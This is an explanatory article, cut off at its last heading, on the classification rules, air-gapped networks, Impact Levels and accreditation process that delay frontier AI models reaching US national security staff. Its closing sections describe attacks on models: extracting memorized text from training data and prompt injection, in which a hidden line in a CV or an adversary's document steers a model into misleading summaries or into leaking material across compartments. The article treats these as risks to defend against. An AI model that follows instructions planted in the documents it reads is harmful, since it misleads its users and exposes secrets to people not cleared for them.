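# Classification barriers to hands-on use of frontier AI models in national security agencies

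## Secret networks, frontier models and what counts as hands-on use

Military and intelligence agencies do their secret work on computer networks with no open connection to the internet. Nearly everyone who uses frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date, does so over the internet. So for some years after chatbots became available to the public in late 2022, many analysts and officers could not ask these models about their own work. Many judged the technology from briefings or from using personal accounts at home. Starting in 2024, companies and agencies installed models in government and classified clouds. Most of the public record on this is American, as are the rules described below.

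Hands-on use means that an official gives a model tasks and judges the results directly. Reading about a model or attending a briefing on it does not count.

### Levels, compartments and need to know

President Barack Obama set out the rules for classified information in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office, a branch of the National Archives, administers. The order has three levels, based on the harm a leak could do. Officials mark information confidential if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, secret if they could expect serious damage, and top secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave damage". They must be able to identify or describe the damage at every level.

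A clearance alone does not give a person access to all information at its level. Under the order, people may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know the information. An analyst of Russian submarines with a top secret clearance is not entitled to see top secret files about North Korean missiles.

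Agencies further restrict their most sensitive material by placing it in compartments, which are open only to cleared people who need to know the information. In intelligence work, this material is usually called sensitive compartmented information. Special access programs are a related restriction and are supposed to be rare. The order allows one when a statute requires it, or when the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary criteria for access would not protect it.

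The order requires anyone who copies, extracts or summarizes classified information to carry its markings over to the new document. By the same logic, a question that paraphrases a secret report is itself secret, whether it is put to a person or a chatbot.

### Networks, rooms and the air gap

The order also obliges agency heads to keep unauthorized people out of the computers that hold classified information. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (Vincent 2026), does this largely by running separate networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified work, SIPRNet secret work, and JWICS top secret work, including compartmented intelligence. An officer may have two or three computers on one desk, one for each network. Only NIPRNet connects to the public internet, and it does so through access points that the Pentagon controls, so administrators can block websites there.

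People call this separation an air gap, meaning that a network is physically separate from the internet and from other networks. In practice, the separation is less absolute than the term suggests. The closest thing to an official description is in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the rulebook for cloud companies from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which develops the Pentagon's security requirements for computer systems. The guide requires a company that hosts secret data to dedicate the whole infrastructure to that purpose and keep it separate from the company's other infrastructure. It also requires users to reach that infrastructure over private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits.

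However, cross-domain services can inspect data and pass it between networks of different classification. The U.S. Army (2025) reported that commercial versions were already available in government clouds up to the secret level. These services let selected data through under rules the agency sets, but they do not provide an open connection to a company's server.

Compartmented intelligence work takes place in a room called a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets uniform security requirements for all their SCIFs in a directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*. According to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), the director ordered in January 2025 that every SCIF in the country, and every equivalent room for special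 access programs, must meet the directive's standard by the end of 2028.

Personal phones and outside laptops are normally not allowed in rooms used for classified work. A phone is a computer with a microphone, a camera and several radios, and ODNI warned in 2005 guidelines that the processors in portable devices can interact electrically or optically with the systems in the room. According to a checklist item in STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2025), a wireless device near classified work could lead directly to a compromise, whether intentional or accidental.

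Neither text is a total ban, since officials can review and approve particular devices. But approval only allows a device into the room. It does not connect the classified network to anything or make it lawful to type a secret into a public chatbot.

### Why the internet service stops at the door

For present purposes a frontier model has three parts. The weights are the numbers, commonly hundreds of billions of them or more, that training has fixed and that determine how the model turns input into output. The servers are racks of specialized chips that hold the weights in memory and do the arithmetic. The interface is whatever the user touches: a web page, a phone app, or a programming connection through which other software sends requests. (The White House draws the boundary much wider. Its definition of the "AI technology stack", in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026),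 also takes in networking, data pipelines and security measures.)

When someone types a question into a consumer chatbot, the text travels to a data center, where servers break it into short fragments called tokens and run them through the model's weights to produce the next token of the answer. The servers repeat this until the answer is complete, usually sending the text back as it forms. The user's own machine does little more than send the question and display the answer.

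In a SCIF, the computers that hold classified information have no connection to the AI company's servers, and staff leave their phones, which could connect, in lockers outside. Connecting the classified computers to those servers would not help, because any prompt that quoted a secret report would put the quoted text on machines whose operators may lack clearance and certainly have no need to know.

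The remedy is to run the model inside the secret network, where the data is. Someone has to copy the weights onto servers there and build an interface, and a named official has to accept the risk in writing before anybody logs in. National security agencies depend on computing and models that private companies built, as a former AI officer at the National Security Agency points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the company usually has to agree too. If a developer publishes its weights, the agency can download them without that agreement, but it still needs the chips and the official's written acceptance of the risk.

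Models on secret networks can also fall behind the public versions. DISA expects the infrastructure of a secret cloud service to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial infrastructure, but this applies only to the infrastructure on the day of approval. When the company releases a better model to the public, the secret service does not have it until someone transfers the new weights.

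### Impact Levels

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an Impact Level (IL) based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. The numbering skips 1 and 3 because DISA began with six levels and later dropped those two, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

| Level | Data | How Pentagon users normally connect |
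|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | Internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard | NIPRNet |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet or other approved private circuits |
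| IL7 | No definition in DISA's 2025 guide; officials and reporters use it for systems above IL6 | Not specified |

Official texts do not agree on whether the level in the last row exists. In May 2026 the War Department announced in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies would deploy their AI in "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments", but it did not define IL7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described IL7 as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

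DISA's guide of January 2025 stops at IL6, which covers secret work. For work above secret, a short note refers readers to cloud services that the intelligence agencies have approved for those levels. In a purchasing memo later that year, the U.S. Army (2025) put "IL 6" next to "Secret" but no number next to "Top Secret". The safest reading is that IL7 is a convenient label for top secret systems and that, unlike IL6, it has no public rulebook.

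DISA grants an Impact Level authorization to a particular service, not to the company or the model. News that a chatbot "has IL5" means that officials have approved one service running that model for sensitive unclassified data, and the same model may not be available on SIPRNet at all.

### Four grades of contact

"Officials now have access to AI" can describe very different situations. Following one task through four of these situations helps to separate them. Suppose an analyst has 3,000 shipping reports and wants to know which ones mention the same front company under different spellings.

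An analyst's most limited contact with a model is a briefing or demonstration, in which a vendor or colleague might show it matching names in some documents. The presenter chose the documents and probably rehearsed, so the analyst learns that the model can do the task but very little about how often it makes mistakes. This is not hands-on use unless the analyst takes over the keyboard.

An analyst with a consumer account at home has hands-on use of a model, which may well be newer than any available at the office. But the analyst cannot upload classified reports or mention a company whose name is secret, and so can only test the model on things like newspaper articles, holiday plans or a child's homework. These tests give a fair sense of how fluent the model is, but the analyst still has to guess whether it can do the analyst's job.

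A government-hosted chat window allows real work up to the classification level of its network. The main example is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models for unclassified work. Vincent reported that when the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to it in August 2026, officials described a product that "centers on chat, files, projects, and custom GPTs", with more features to follow. A custom GPT is a saved version of the chatbot with standing instructions. If the shipping reports are unclassified, the analyst can upload them in batches and ask about each batch, but secret reports can't be used in this window, however good the model is.

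The fullest form of hands-on use is working with a model that has agents, programming access and the user's own files. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It takes a step, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result, and continues until it finishes the task or gets stuck. For example, an analyst can point an agent at a folder of files, and it will write a script to extract every company name, group the likely matches, recheck the doubtful ones and return a table. The analyst can then check the table against known cases. Someone who has only used a chat window may not know that this is possible, or be aware of the new ways it can fail.

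The line between using a chat window and using an agent is blurry in practice. The War Department stated in May 2026 that personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil in five months, but it did not explain what it counted as an agent. The word can cover both a saved set of instructions for filling in a travel form and software that works alone for hours, so the count does not show how many people used the more autonomous kind.

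The age of the model also matters. Someone using a year-old model through an excellent government interface may have a worse idea of the frontier than someone using a current model on a phone. The White House acknowledged the problem in its June 2026 memorandum, which told agencies to rewrite their purchasing procedures within 120 days to close "the capability gap" between what the public and national security staff can use. The memorandum did not measure the gap. Assessing any office in a given year therefore requires knowing which of the four grades its people had, on which network, and how old the model was.

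### The question at stake

These barriers affect more than routine office work because the staff concerned also advise on AI, buy it and plan against it. The same memorandum directs the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting and analyzing foreign AI technologies, and it orders a curriculum to keep relevant staff literate in what frontier models can and cannot do. It doesn't specify how to teach this, so the curriculum could consist of supervised work with a current model or only a slide presentation.

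The choice matters only if people who advise on AI, buy it or plan against it judge it differently once they have used it. There are decent reasons to expect that they do. Models do well on some tasks and poorly on others that look just like them. A user who brings familiar work will notice this quickly, while a vendor's demonstration can avoid the tasks a model does poorly.

There are also reasons to doubt that hands-on use improves judgment of AI. An afternoon with a chatbot is a tiny sample, and specialists who test a model on thousands of questions may know far more about it than a satisfied user does. People who seek out a new tool probably already thought well of it, so a difference between users and non-users may not come from using it. Hands-on use may also make judgment worse, as when an official tries a weak model once and dismisses the whole field.

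## How a model gets approved for a secret network

Before a model can run on a secret network, it needs an authorization to operate (ATO), which is a written acceptance of the risk. Accreditation is the process of security testing and review that ends in an ATO. Agencies accredit a chatbot in much the same way as an email server or a payroll program. Before 2026, accreditation could take a year and a half or longer, and by then the public had moved on to newer models.

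### The federal framework

The template for accreditation is the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes security standards for ordinary federal computer systems, and these apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve. Those officials approved this framework, which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies helped to write.

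It has seven steps. Suppose an agency wants to put a chatbot on SIPRNet so that analysts can ask it about secret reports.

1. Prepare: the agency names the people responsible for the system and decides how much risk it can tolerate.
2. Categorize: staff grade the harm that would follow if someone stole the system's data, altered it or took the system offline. For this chatbot theft matters most, since analysts could manage without it for a day.
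3. Select: staff choose security controls from a standard catalog, such as rules on who may log in and what the system must record.
4. Implement: engineers put the controls in place and document them.
5. Assess: testers check that the controls work.
6. Authorize: a senior official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
7. Monitor: staff watch the running system for changes and new weaknesses.

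Formally, only the official at step 6 can refuse approval. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* lists the documents that official receives: a summary, a security and privacy plan, the assessors' reports, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known weaknesses and dates for fixing them. Approved systems often have known weaknesses. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Pentagon officials end up accepting even critical ones to keep systems available to users.

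A project can stall well before step 6. The Atlantic Council also found that the Pentagon has few teams of assessors, who review all the documents by hand, and that projects often wait for a place in their schedule. A fully booked team delays a chatbot without rejecting it, and faces no consequences for the delay.

### FedRAMP and the Pentagon's cloud approval

Frontier models mostly reach agencies as part of a commercial cloud service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, lets agencies share one security review of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. An independent assessor tests the service against a standard set of controls, and a 2022 law requires agencies that reuse the results to presume they are adequate.

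Each agency still issues its own ATO, so each can still refuse. However, an agency head who wants security requirements beyond FedRAMP's has to find a demonstrable need for them. An agency that holds out for more therefore has to explain why, which most of this process doesn't require of people who refuse.

FedRAMP covers only unclassified data, so FedRAMP authorization isn't enough to put a model on SIPRNet. For the Pentagon's unclassified levels, DISA starts from the FedRAMP results and adds its own requirements at IL4 and IL5. At IL6, which covers secret data, the company has to meet the stricter rules for national security systems and supply the dedicated infrastructure that DISA's guide requires.

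If DISA is satisfied, it grants the service a provisional authorization. It is provisional because a Pentagon office that wants to use the service still needs an ATO from its own authorizing official. A refusal at either step mainly hurts the people who wanted the model. A refusal by DISA keeps the service away from most of the Pentagon at that level, while a refusal by a local official affects only the systems in that official's charge.

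### Directive 503 and the authorizing official

The intelligence agencies work under ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*. The current version, dated October 2024, covers every system that handles sensitive compartmented information and other systems that the agencies run mainly on intelligence funds.

The head of each agency appoints one or more authorizing officials, and the job normally goes to the chief information officer. An authorizing official must be a government employee, so an agency cannot leave the approval decision to a contractor or the AI company. The official appoints a separate security assessor, who examines the system's management, operations and technical controls. The assessor can report a problem but cannot approve or refuse the system.

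The official then weighs the assessment against mission needs, budget, schedule, counterintelligence concerns, information sharing and civil liberties. Under the directive, the official can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, or not authorize it, and has to give written reasons in each case. Conditions on a chatbot might limit it to one office or block its access to certain files.

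Officials can speed up approval by delegating some decisions, but only for systems where a breach would do low or moderate harm. Moderate harm is defined as "serious" and high harm as "severe or catastrophic". A breach of a model with access to thousands of top secret reports would be hard to classify as only serious, so the senior official will probably have to sign the approval personally.

These steps all concern security and privacy. ICD 503 does not require the assessor to check whether a model's answers are correct, and the Pentagon likewise treats testing and evaluation as a separate step from the ATO. A model can therefore receive an ATO and still be of little use to analysts.

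### What a refusal costs the official

ICD 503 sets no penalty for refusing to approve a system. It directs agencies to accept only the minimum risk that the mission requires, and a cautious official could cite this to support nearly any refusal. If an official approves a chatbot that then exposes a source's name, the official's signature and reasons are on file. The harm from a refusal is harder to trace, because analysts keep reading the reports themselves and nobody can say with much confidence what they missed.

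The reporting duties are one-sided in the same way. An authorizing official must notify the intelligence community's chief information officer after accepting a component with high remaining risk on a system where a breach would do severe harm. The directive doesn't require anyone to report what an agency lost by going without a system.

There is also some pressure to approve. The agency head appoints the official and bears final responsibility for the decision, so refusing a model the head badly wants could be uncomfortable. A policy text can't show how often officials face this pressure.

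A January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the pressure to approve models explicit at the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). It lists ATOs among the "blockers" that staff must eliminate. It also orders a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The memorandum sets no punishment for officials who reject a model, but they may now have to defend the decision to people assigned to remove barriers.

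### Updates and second agencies

An authorization to operate (ATO) covers one system on one network. Under ICD 503, an official has to evaluate a system separately on the unclassified, secret and top secret networks, so an agency needs three approvals to offer the same chatbot on all three.

The process is less clear when the company releases a better model. ICD 503 doesn't mention AI or model weights, so the authorizing official has to judge whether new weights amount to a routine software update or a new system. If the servers, the interface and the login rules stay the same, so do most of the controls that the assessors tested, and the official can reasonably review only what changed. The argument for a fuller review is that the model is the part of the system that reads the secret documents and writes the answers.

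The Atlantic Council reported that officials often approve software for one to three years after a one-time review, with security scans sometimes run only monthly or quarterly in between. NIST's framework encourages officials to rely on continuous monitoring rather than a full review every few years. This approach, called ongoing authorization, suits models much better. The January memorandum also directs program managers to buy AI systems with replaceable components, so that engineers can swap in a new model without rebuilding everything around it.

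When a second agency wants a model that another agency has already approved, it is supposed to reuse the first agency's work, a practice officials call reciprocity. ICD 503 requires intelligence agencies to accept each other's security assessments "to the maximum extent practical" and without further testing, unless the second agency's authorizing official deems more testing necessary, which is a large exception. The second agency should also test anything that differs in its own setup, and reciprocity doesn't entitle it to the first agency's data.

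An official who thinks that accepting another agency's decision would create unacceptable risk has to refer the matter to the community's chief information officer, who mediates and, if mediation fails, makes recommendations to the agency's head. Refusing another agency's approval therefore leads to a dispute in front of senior people, though an official can avoid most of this by asking for more tests. Agencies can also avoid the problem by sharing a single service, because the community's chief information officer is normally the authorizing official for services that the whole community uses.

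Reciprocity has been official policy for years, but people still complain that it doesn't happen. In 2019, the Department of Defense's *Primary Recommendation B3* proposed making it the default and requiring the Pentagon's chief information officer to approve every exception, expressly to discourage them. In a sponsored article in Defense One (2026), Matt Conner, a former chief information security officer for the intelligence community, described a "disconnect" between what people expect of reciprocity and what is happening.

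Conner's employer, Second Front Systems, paid for the article and sells help with getting software authorized. It also commissioned a survey of 200 Pentagon decision makers involved in ATOs, of whom 97% said more reciprocity would improve approval times. That result is weak evidence, because reciprocity almost by definition reduces the work of approval. Conner's remark is better evidence, because Conner had been an authorizing official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but it is one person's account.

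### Reported approval times

Most public figures for approval times come from people with a reason to present them favorably, who rarely state when they started counting. In April 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said software approval took "months or years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authority To Operate*.

Arrington's answer was a program to approve software faster. The Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) announced the program, which was meant to use AI tools to shorten the review, and MeriTalk (2025) reported a starting date of June 1. Carpenter's July presentation, *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025), listed a 90-day deadline for writing the framework and the implementation plan, not for approving any product. The program covers software in general, so it doesn't show how fast the Pentagon approves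 frontier models.

Newer AI vendors said the military had cut the time for bringing them onto secret and top secret systems to less than three months, according to KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, a Reuters story from May 2026. The process had previously taken 18 months or longer. That matches the 18 months that Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) gives for Microsoft's top secret GPT-4 service.

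The evidence for the three-month figure is weaker. It comes from companies that Reuters did not name, all of which were competing for Pentagon business. The speedup also came after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which it labeled a supply-chain risk in March 2026 in a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Reuters published its story less than three months later, so some of the companies may have been describing a schedule they expected to meet. The Pentagon also badly needed to replace Anthropic at the time, and a company that applies when the need is less urgent may wait longer.

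*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August 2026 New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives an even shorter time. An anonymous Pentagon official, rebutting the charge that the Pentagon is slow, said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The story doesn't identify the network, and if it was the unclassified NIPRNet, the figure has no bearing on secret work.

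Bringing in a new vendor means reviewing its infrastructure, staff and controls for the first time. Google was already a supplier, so the four days probably covered only replacing one model with another in a service that officials had already approved. The drop from 18 months to three months to four days therefore doesn't show a steady improvement, and an agency that updates models quickly could still take a year to admit a new company.

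The January memorandum directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable "within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, gives the same interpretation. The 30-day target binds the CDAO and, through purchasing, the vendors, but it doesn't set a deadline for authorizing officials. The passage also doesn't specify a network, although elsewhere the memorandum promises frontier models to staff "at all classification levels".

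### What a delay means in capability

These delays can be measured by how much AI improves while an agency waits. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the time horizon of the best public models grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/3.6 during a delay of *t* months.

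METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had earlier estimated a slower rate of about 131 days per doubling for models released since 2023. The table uses both rates.

| Delay | Event | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth at that rate | Growth at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Admitting a new vendor, before 2026 | 5 | 32 times | 18 times |
| 3 months | Admitting a new vendor, spring 2026 | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
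| 30 days | Target for updates | 0.3 | 21% | 17% |
| 4 days | Reported Gemini update | 0.04 | 3% | 2% |

An 18-month approval that finished before 2026 must have begun by mid-2024, so the slower rate probably fits it better. As a rough check, METR measured time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, a factor of about 27 in 20 months, although it used new and harder tasks for the later figure.

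The estimate for the long delay is very sensitive to the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But over five doublings, a doubling time 10% longer would lower the factor of 32 to about 23, and one 10% shorter would raise it to about 47. The same change makes almost no difference for the shorter delays.

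A factor of 32 in time horizon also doesn't mean that a model is 32 times as useful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The tasks are also mostly software tasks, so the table doesn't apply directly to an analyst's judgment about a foreign leader. A model that is 18 months old might translate an intercepted message nearly as well as a new one but be far worse at writing and running a program to match company names across 3,000 shipping reports.

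The table also assumes that the agency installs the same model it started with. If the vendor substitutes a newer one during the review, the agency will get a more current model than the table suggests. An agency that spends 18 months on approval and then leaves the model in place for a year will end up using a 30-month-old model. For someone who wants to know what current AI can do, regular updates may matter more than a fast first approval.

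### The argument over speed

In *Spy vs. AI*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Anne Neuberger, President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, argued that the United States must be first to benefit from AI, first to protect itself from enemies who use it, and first to use it in line with the law and democratic values. The essay calls for speed in general but doesn't propose changes to ATOs.

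In *Anne Neuberger on AI*, The Record's 2025 interview about AI and cyber policy, Neuberger agreed that officials sometimes let the perfect be the enemy of the good, and recommended trying something good enough and then going back to assess it. ICD 503 already permits something like this, since an official can authorize a system with conditions and revisit them.

Neuberger had also been the NSA's first chief risk officer. An article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, drew on that experience to discuss intelligence agencies' aversion to risk and their habit of looking at risks one at a time. This seems a fair criticism of many ATO decisions. An official who considers only the chance of a leak, and not the harm from analysts working without the tool, will refuse approval too often.

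The CDAO's *Operation Vulcan Logic*, which describes the office's own authorization scheme, makes the narrower argument that delay is itself a security risk, because staff keep using legacy systems that are often less secure. This should appeal to authorizing officials, since judging that kind of risk is their job. But the argument works best for software that replaces something old, and a chatbot on a secret network often replaces nothing. Hegseth's memorandum goes much further, asserting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but it doesn't estimate either set of risks.

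In *Stewards of Mission Risk*, Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026) object to the picture of the authorizing official as an obstacle or a bureaucratic signature, calling it a "harsh misrepresentation". Letteer was an authorizing official for the Marine Corps, and the other two are former chief information officers of DISA. In a companion article, *The ATO Bottleneck*, Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026) contend that slow approvals are rarely one party's fault. They point to the complexity of the process, changing security requirements, and vendors and government program managers who often arrive unprepared.

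They have an interest in spreading the blame, but the reported times give them some support. If approval times for AI vendors really fell from 18 months to under three while ICD 503 and the NIST framework stayed in force, those rules can't have required most of the wait. Much of it was probably queues, low priority and poor preparation. But officials under pressure may instead be checking less now, and the published times don't show which explanation is right.

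NIST's cybersecurity lead, Victoria Yan Pillitteri, said that agencies often treat a framework for judging risk as a rigid checklist, and that an agency that finds ATOs a bottleneck has "a cultural problem", according to MeriTalk's *OMB, NIST Push Changes to Speed ATO Approvals Across Agencies*.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes a new default: a valid ATO from any Pentagon or intelligence official would let others field the system immediately, provided that it belongs to a defined class and meets published critical controls. Testers would keep attacking the AI to find its weaknesses, and a "no list" would exclude certain high-risk platforms and missions. The proposal has a precedent in unclassified work, where Congress created a similar presumption for FedRAMP.

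CSET nevertheless rejects an earlier recommendation from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, to skip all compliance checks before authorization. It argues that fining a vendor won't repair the damage if an unassessed system exposes secrets. This argument is persuasive for secret networks, where a leak is usually permanent, but less so for a chatbot that helps with travel forms on NIPRNet.

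Faster reciprocity also depends on the first agency having checked for the right risks. The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI* warns that AI adds uncertainty to the usual network and data risks, because a system can work as designed and still be unreliable or open to manipulation. If the first agency checked only the ordinary controls, every agency that accepts its ATO will inherit any risks those controls missed.

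## Why secrecy is harder to keep with a language model

Ordinary security controls mostly govern who can open which file. They do much less when people get information from files through a language model, because a user can then learn what a file contains without opening it. An agency would be unlikely to announce that its model had leaked secrets, so the public case for caution rests on engineering arguments and experiments with commercial models and office software.

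### Training one model on everything

Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, said that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if an agency trains a model on all its files and gives every analyst an account (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). In his example, an Iraq analyst who should not see what covert sources report about Chinese military technology could ask the model for the real names of all the agency's sources in some part of Asia.

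Raymond now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for a rival design, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But the research mostly supports his point. A model has memorized a text if its weights hold the text in some form, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers normally count only matches of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because a shorter match could be a coincidence. In earlier work, Cooper and others extracted a nearly verbatim copy of an entire Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta publishes.

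That result may not carry over to an agency's files. Repetition makes memorization more likely, and a famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, while a secret report might appear once. Users also can't extract everything a model has memorized. Cooper wrote the 2026 note to criticize a paper that counted matches of only five words and, in Cooper's view, greatly overstated how much of various books people could extract from models.

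The 37-word standard is for proving that a model memorized something, but a much shorter leak, such as a source's two-word name, can do harm. A model can also leak a document by paraphrasing it, even in answer to an innocent question, as Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*.

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft reviewed the usual defenses and concluded that none guarantees secrecy. Removing duplicate text from the training data makes memorization less likely but doesn't rule it out. Output filters detect patterns such as identity numbers, but not whether an answer came from a document the user isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record affects the model much. But a secret program can produce thousands of related reports, and enough noise to hide them all would make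 the model nearly useless.

They therefore propose a strict rule that a user may have access to a model only if that user may read every document in its training data. A model for a group can then train only on documents that every member may read. Adding a person to the group can shrink this set of documents but never enlarge it.

Suppose the Iraq, China and Korea desks share 1,000 reports, and each has another 5,000 of its own. A single model for all three desks could train on only the 1,000 shared reports, out of 16,000 in total. Three separate models could train on 6,000 each, but the agency would then have to build, approve and update all three.

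Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product applies the rule by looking for a large set of documents that a large group of staff are all allowed to read. Finding the best combination is computationally very hard, so the software starts from existing access lists. This suits a company where a few lists cover most files, but it would work less well for an agency with many small compartments.

Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told German that the problem is "kind of a Catch-22". If an agency feeds a model enough, "it knows too much", and if the agency doesn't, the model can't do its job. The shared model in the example is safe, but it lacks 15,000 reports.

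Researchers have also tried to build permissions into the model. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes a scheme with a separate add-on module for each access level. *Permit* (2026) argues that the overhead of such schemes grows with the number of roles and levels. Engineers can't simply restrict access to part of a model, because its knowledge is spread across the whole network. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes steering the model's internal activity away from forbidden answers. This may make leaks rarer, but an official who must formally accept the risk of exposing a source would probably want stronger assurance.

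### What a question gives away

An agency can also leak secrets without training a model. In March 2023, David C and Paul J explained how in *ChatGPT and large language models*. Both were technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

A language model does not automatically add users' questions to its weights, so it won't repeat an analyst's question to the next person who asks about the same subject. But the company that runs the service can see the questions and stores them. It will almost certainly use them at some point to develop the service or the model, so a later version could contain them.

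A question can be sensitive even if it contains no secrets, because of who asks it and when. One example is a chief executive asking how best to lay off an employee. Similarly, an agency might ask about the depth of a particular harbor. That question would mean little coming from a student, but if it came from an account at a naval intelligence office, followed by questions about tides and nearby power stations, it could give away an operation.

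Viggh and Tsagaratos, who work at the defense research center MIT Lincoln Laboratory, argue for air-gapped AI in *Securing Intelligence* (2026), partly because cloud providers have "complete visibility into client queries". They cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT.

Hackers might also steal the stored questions. In November 2026, hackers breached an unclassified system of the CIA and ODNI, according to *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A single anonymous source said the breach did not affect classified systems, which is the outcome agencies hope for when they separate their networks.

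### What the vendor can see

Running a model inside a secret network keeps queries off the vendor's public service, but the vendor's staff may still maintain the system. David C and Paul J suggested that customers of private models ask whether the vendor's researchers or partners can access the data, in what form, and when an employee may view queries. German adds that documents given to a commercial model may end up in a temporary cache that the provider can see.

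According to Fortune (2026), the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil keeps data within its own environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on that data. This assurance doesn't cover an engineer who reads an analyst's prompt while fixing a fault. Even an engineer with a clearance would have no need to know what the analyst asked.

Vendors may also learn about secret work from their contracts, because a company that builds features to order can guess a good deal about its customer's plans without seeing any prompts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain about the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

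An agency can avoid involving the developer by running a model with published weights on its own machines. Defense One (2026) described startups that adapt such models for classified settings. Sherman Williams, who invests in defense startups, conceded that none of them will beat the big frontier models on reasoning benchmarks, but argued that a model "85% as capable" that works on a poor battlefield network is better than GPT-5 in a data center that troops can't reach. The 85% looks illustrative rather than measured. The argument is weaker for an analyst at headquarters with a reliable connection, who would give up capability mainly to avoid involving the developer.

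### Documents that mislead the model

Text inside a document can change what a model does. If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, an applicant might hide a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. In December 2025, David C explained why it is so hard to stop in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Engineers could fix a similar weakness in databases because databases can keep commands and data apart. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether the user or a stranger wrote it, so engineers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

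Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed because they collect documents that their adversaries wrote, and staff bring these documents across the air gap on purpose. The air gap still limits the damage, because a misled model on a closed network has no direct way to send secrets outside. But the model could write a misleading summary, or put material from one compartment into a draft for someone who isn't cleared for it. Bhatt and colleagues showed that a disclosure like this can get past a person who reviews the draft before sending it. In *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, Dover considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries.

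David C recommends designing systems so that a misled model can do little harm. One rule is that a model reading a document should have no more privileges than whoever wrote it. A model reading a captured foreign letter would therefore have no access to the agency's secret files. But comparing the letter with what the agency already knows is a large part of the analyst's job, so the rule creates another version of Harding's Catch-22.

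### One question in a retrieval system

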